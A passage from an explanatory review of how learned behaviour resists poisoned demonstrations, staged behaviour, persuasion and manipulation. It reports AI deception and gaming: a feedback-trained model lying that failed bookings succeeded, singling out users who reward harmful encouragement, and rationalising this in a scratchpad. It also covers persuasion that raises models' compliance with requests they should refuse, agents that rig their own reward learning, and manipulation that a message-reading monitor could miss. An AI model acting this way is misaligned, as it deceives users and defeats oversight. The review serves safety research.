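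Hussein and colleagues' own method, a form of cloning, weights each demonstration and favours those that together make the learned behaviour least random. A demonstration that contradicts the others adds randomness, so its weight falls, in some cases to zero. The method kept working until the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the good ones, at which point every method's performance was close to random.

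*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) reports that another form of cloning designed to resist bad data nearly matched the expert in simulated tasks with up to 20% of the data corrupted. In some of these tests, the corrupted actions were the most extreme possible, which probably made them easier to spot. The fish recipes would be much harder to catch by looking for contradictions, because no harmless recipe contains fish. Asking the demonstrator when unsure wouldn't help an imitator either if the poisoner is the one who answers.

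Baines and colleagues' tests with contrary examples offer direct comparative evidence on stated reasons, but the results are mixed. Documents explaining the spec gave Qwen2.5 some protection, while those in the shipping experiment gave none.

### Staged behaviour

A system that infers people's goals treats their behaviour as evidence, and people who know they are being watched can choose what evidence to give. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes literal people, who simply pursue their goals, from pedagogic people, who act in a way that teaches their goals to an observer.

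In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't allowed, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is literal, Bayes' rule gives

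P(grass allowed) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

If it assumes that the person is pedagogic, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if possible.

Now suppose the grass is allowed, but a neighbour who wants to keep the robot off it makes a show of taking the pavement. After that one walk, the first robot's estimate of the chance that the grass is allowed falls to 33%, while the second robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. A robot that expects to be taught learns quickly from an honest teacher, but a dishonest one can easily fool it.

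The second robot could allow for deception. If it gives a 20% chance that the person would take the pavement whatever the rule, its estimate falls only to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%. Repeating the walk doesn't lower it further, because a deceiver would repeat it too. But an honest teacher can't settle the question this way either. The robot must also consider whether the person intends to mislead it, as well as infer their goal.

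Milli and Dragan didn't study deception, but they did compare the costs of misjudging whether someone is teaching. Writing U(person, robot) for how well a pair does together, they proved that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because a pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't, and the third because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't.

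They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids where each tile colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. The literal robot was more accurate at inferring which colours were safe from the first group. It was also slightly more accurate with the second group, though that difference could be chance. This may be partly because people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

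Some people want to hide their goals from an observer altogether. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of forest rangers who need to patrol where the animals are without leading poachers to them. One existing method makes the patrols as random as possible while keeping their average value above a minimum.

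Chirra and colleagues proved that randomising patrols doesn't hide the goal from a standard form of IRL. As long as the patrols are better than random ones, an observer who knows how often the rangers visit each place can recover a reward function that ranks every possible patrol policy correctly. Randomising amounts to lowering β, which makes the rangers' preferences show less clearly in their behaviour but doesn't change the order of those preferences.

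Their alternative misleads the observer by adding an "anti-reward" for going where an ideal patrol wouldn't. The rangers then visit some worthless places as if they mattered, while still meeting the minimum. In simulations, this hid the reward function much better than randomising did, but only slightly better than adding noise to the agent's calculations. The correlation between the true and inferred rewards was 0.03 with the anti-reward and 0.09 with noise in one setting, and 0.30 and 0.31 in another. However, noise makes it harder to control how much performance the agent gives up.

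Chirra and colleagues also tested observers who knew about the deception and fitted a reward function to only part of the behaviour. These observers did no better than ordinary IRL, though there may be better ways to use that knowledge. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to a radar that chooses suboptimal responses to hide its strategy from an adversary.

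A clone of the deceptive rangers would repeat their decoy visits but also keep visiting the animals about as often as the rangers did. A system that concluded the empty valleys mattered most might send every patrol there. Copying therefore seems to limit the damage from staged behaviour, as it did with the misread taxi driver. These studies didn't train clones to check this. They also measured how well someone can hide a goal, which is probably easier than planting a particular false one.

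### Pressure and false arguments

Unlike a driving clone, a language model that learned to refuse requests by copying refusals can still be swayed by argument, because it also learned from a great deal of text in which people give in to authority and insistence.

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and to shared identity, on GPT-4o-mini. The techniques raised its compliance with requests it was supposed to refuse from 33.3% to 72.0%. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) describes their more rigorous follow-up study of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion also raised compliance in these reasoning models.

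An appeal to shared identity gives nobody a good reason to comply, so these results concern social pressure more than argument. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) notes that many methods for shifting a model's beliefs use nonsensical strings of text, which resemble neither social pressure nor argument. Ignoring reasons wouldn't protect a model against those methods.

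*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) concerns facts instead of rules. One copy of DeepSeek-Chat had up to eight attempts to make another state a falsehood about each of 50 subjects. In the baseline condition, it succeeded for 96% of the subjects. Every attempt was a fresh conversation, so the target couldn't build on its earlier refusals. If the attempts were independent, a one-in-three chance of success on each would produce this result (1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 96%), so a model can resist most individual attempts and still give way to nearly everyone who persists.

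Giving way is sometimes the right response. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued with people for claims that were either true or false. They conceded in 8.0% of conversations when defending a falsehood, but in only 1 of 1,467 when defending a truth. When defending falsehoods, they conceded in 11.0% of conversations if the person disagreed at the start and in 2.6% if the person agreed. A system that responds to reasons should behave roughly this way. However, the models may have recognised the falsehoods from the beginning, in which case their concessions are weak evidence of how well they weighed what people told them.

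OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an attempt to make reasoning a defence. Earlier methods used a written safety policy to label or score a model's replies, but didn't show the model the policy, so it had to work out the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment trains the model on the rules and on reasoning about them. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
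2. Put the relevant policy text in the prompt, have the model reason about it and reply, and keep the examples that another model with access to the policy scores well.
3. Delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and replies.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, again using a judge that can see the policy.

The third step teaches the model to recall the policy for itself, and resembles Anthropic's later method of deleting an instruction before training on the replies it produced. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to disguise a request for help evading the police. The model decodes the request, writes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses.

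OpenAI compared its o1 models, which had this training, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 models achieved a better combination of resisting adversarial prompts and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Answering the harmless questions matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing everything.

But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training. It also reasoned before answering, which might have helped it recognise disguised requests even without having learned the policy. A fair comparison with copying would train two copies of one reasoning model on the same replies, include reasoning about the policy in the training data for only one copy, and then test both on the same attacks and harmless questions.

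Later work suggests the method leaves some problems unsolved. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model and uses this attribution to improve safety at run time. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 still misbehaved often after the supervised stage alone. A manipulative user could also encourage policy misuse by supplying the excuse for it.

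### Learners that influence their teachers

A system that learns its goal while pursuing it may score higher by choosing which goal to learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the most points asks the mother. Even if the child lost a point under either career for asking her, it would still do so, because it would get 9 points instead of 1.

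Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let P(R | h) be the probability that the learner gives to reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it leads to,

Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π the learner might follow. This has to hold from any point in the process, as well as at the start.

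Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, it can swap this goal for making the other side win. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the average doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

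A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, μ, which the learner can discover but not change:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid, where an agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. Each move reduced its score by 0.1 points. The standard learner stayed evenly split between the two careers if it asked nobody. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard learner with an uninfluenceable one that aimed for whatever she would have said.

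| What the parents would say | What the standard learner does | Points by its own reckoning | Points by the mother's answer | Uninfluenceable learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

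In the first row, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", and avoids asking because the answer would lower its score. In the second, it makes a needless trip to hear an answer it could already predict.

The remedy is to ask what people would have said without the agent's influence. For example, developers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function that they would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent can still tamper with what they actually write, but it would learn nothing from this about what they would have written. This approach is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so developers must settle a great deal in advance to make the process uninfluenceable.

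Assistance games meet the stronger condition in theory, because the person's goal θ is drawn at random before the game begins. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on the true goal rather than the person's feedback. In their Minecraft game, persuading the player to praise a misplaced wall would not have raised the assistant's score. Outside training, though, the assistant can act only on its estimate of the goal. Ma and colleagues' shopping assistant has no fixed θ to rely on, because it lets the goal develop in conversation.

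Training directly on people's approval provides no such protection. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The model began with almost no harmful behaviour, but within a few rounds it learned to exploit the ratings. In a booking task, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error. In therapy-like chats, it encouraged harmful habits when users wanted it to. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, from another family, showed the same pattern.

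In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Encouraging everyone would have lost points with the other 98%, so a model scored best by telling the two groups apart. The training rewarded the model for noticing who was easy to influence, although it didn't require the model to attribute mental states.

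Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Raising the share of safety examples in the training data to as much as 75% barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, but it improved scores on standard tests. In the booking task, filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

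Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning. A model's explanations can evidently shift to fit whatever conduct earns approval, so the ability to give reasons offers little protection against manipulation.

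Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated users' feedback is unrealistic in some settings. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, because it requires only a small minority of real users to behave similarly.

A clone trained once on fixed recordings has no score to raise by changing how its teachers behave. It could still copy manipulation in the recordings, and if developers kept retraining it on conversations with its users, the new data would reflect its own influence on them. No experiment appears to have tested a copier, a goal-inferring assistant and an approval-trained model with the same users.

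Manipulation doesn't have to involve conversation. Slater and colleagues had models change characters' beliefs by moving people and objects around. They suggest that an agent could frame another by making misleading evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. They consider it a good sign for alignment that the models did better with true beliefs than with false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the goal involved a false belief.

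But the 40 human participants also found false beliefs harder to produce, because producing one means controlling what a character doesn't see as well as what the character sees. The gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than any reluctance to deceive. Either way, a monitor that read only the messages an agent sent to people could miss manipulation that works by controlling what they see.
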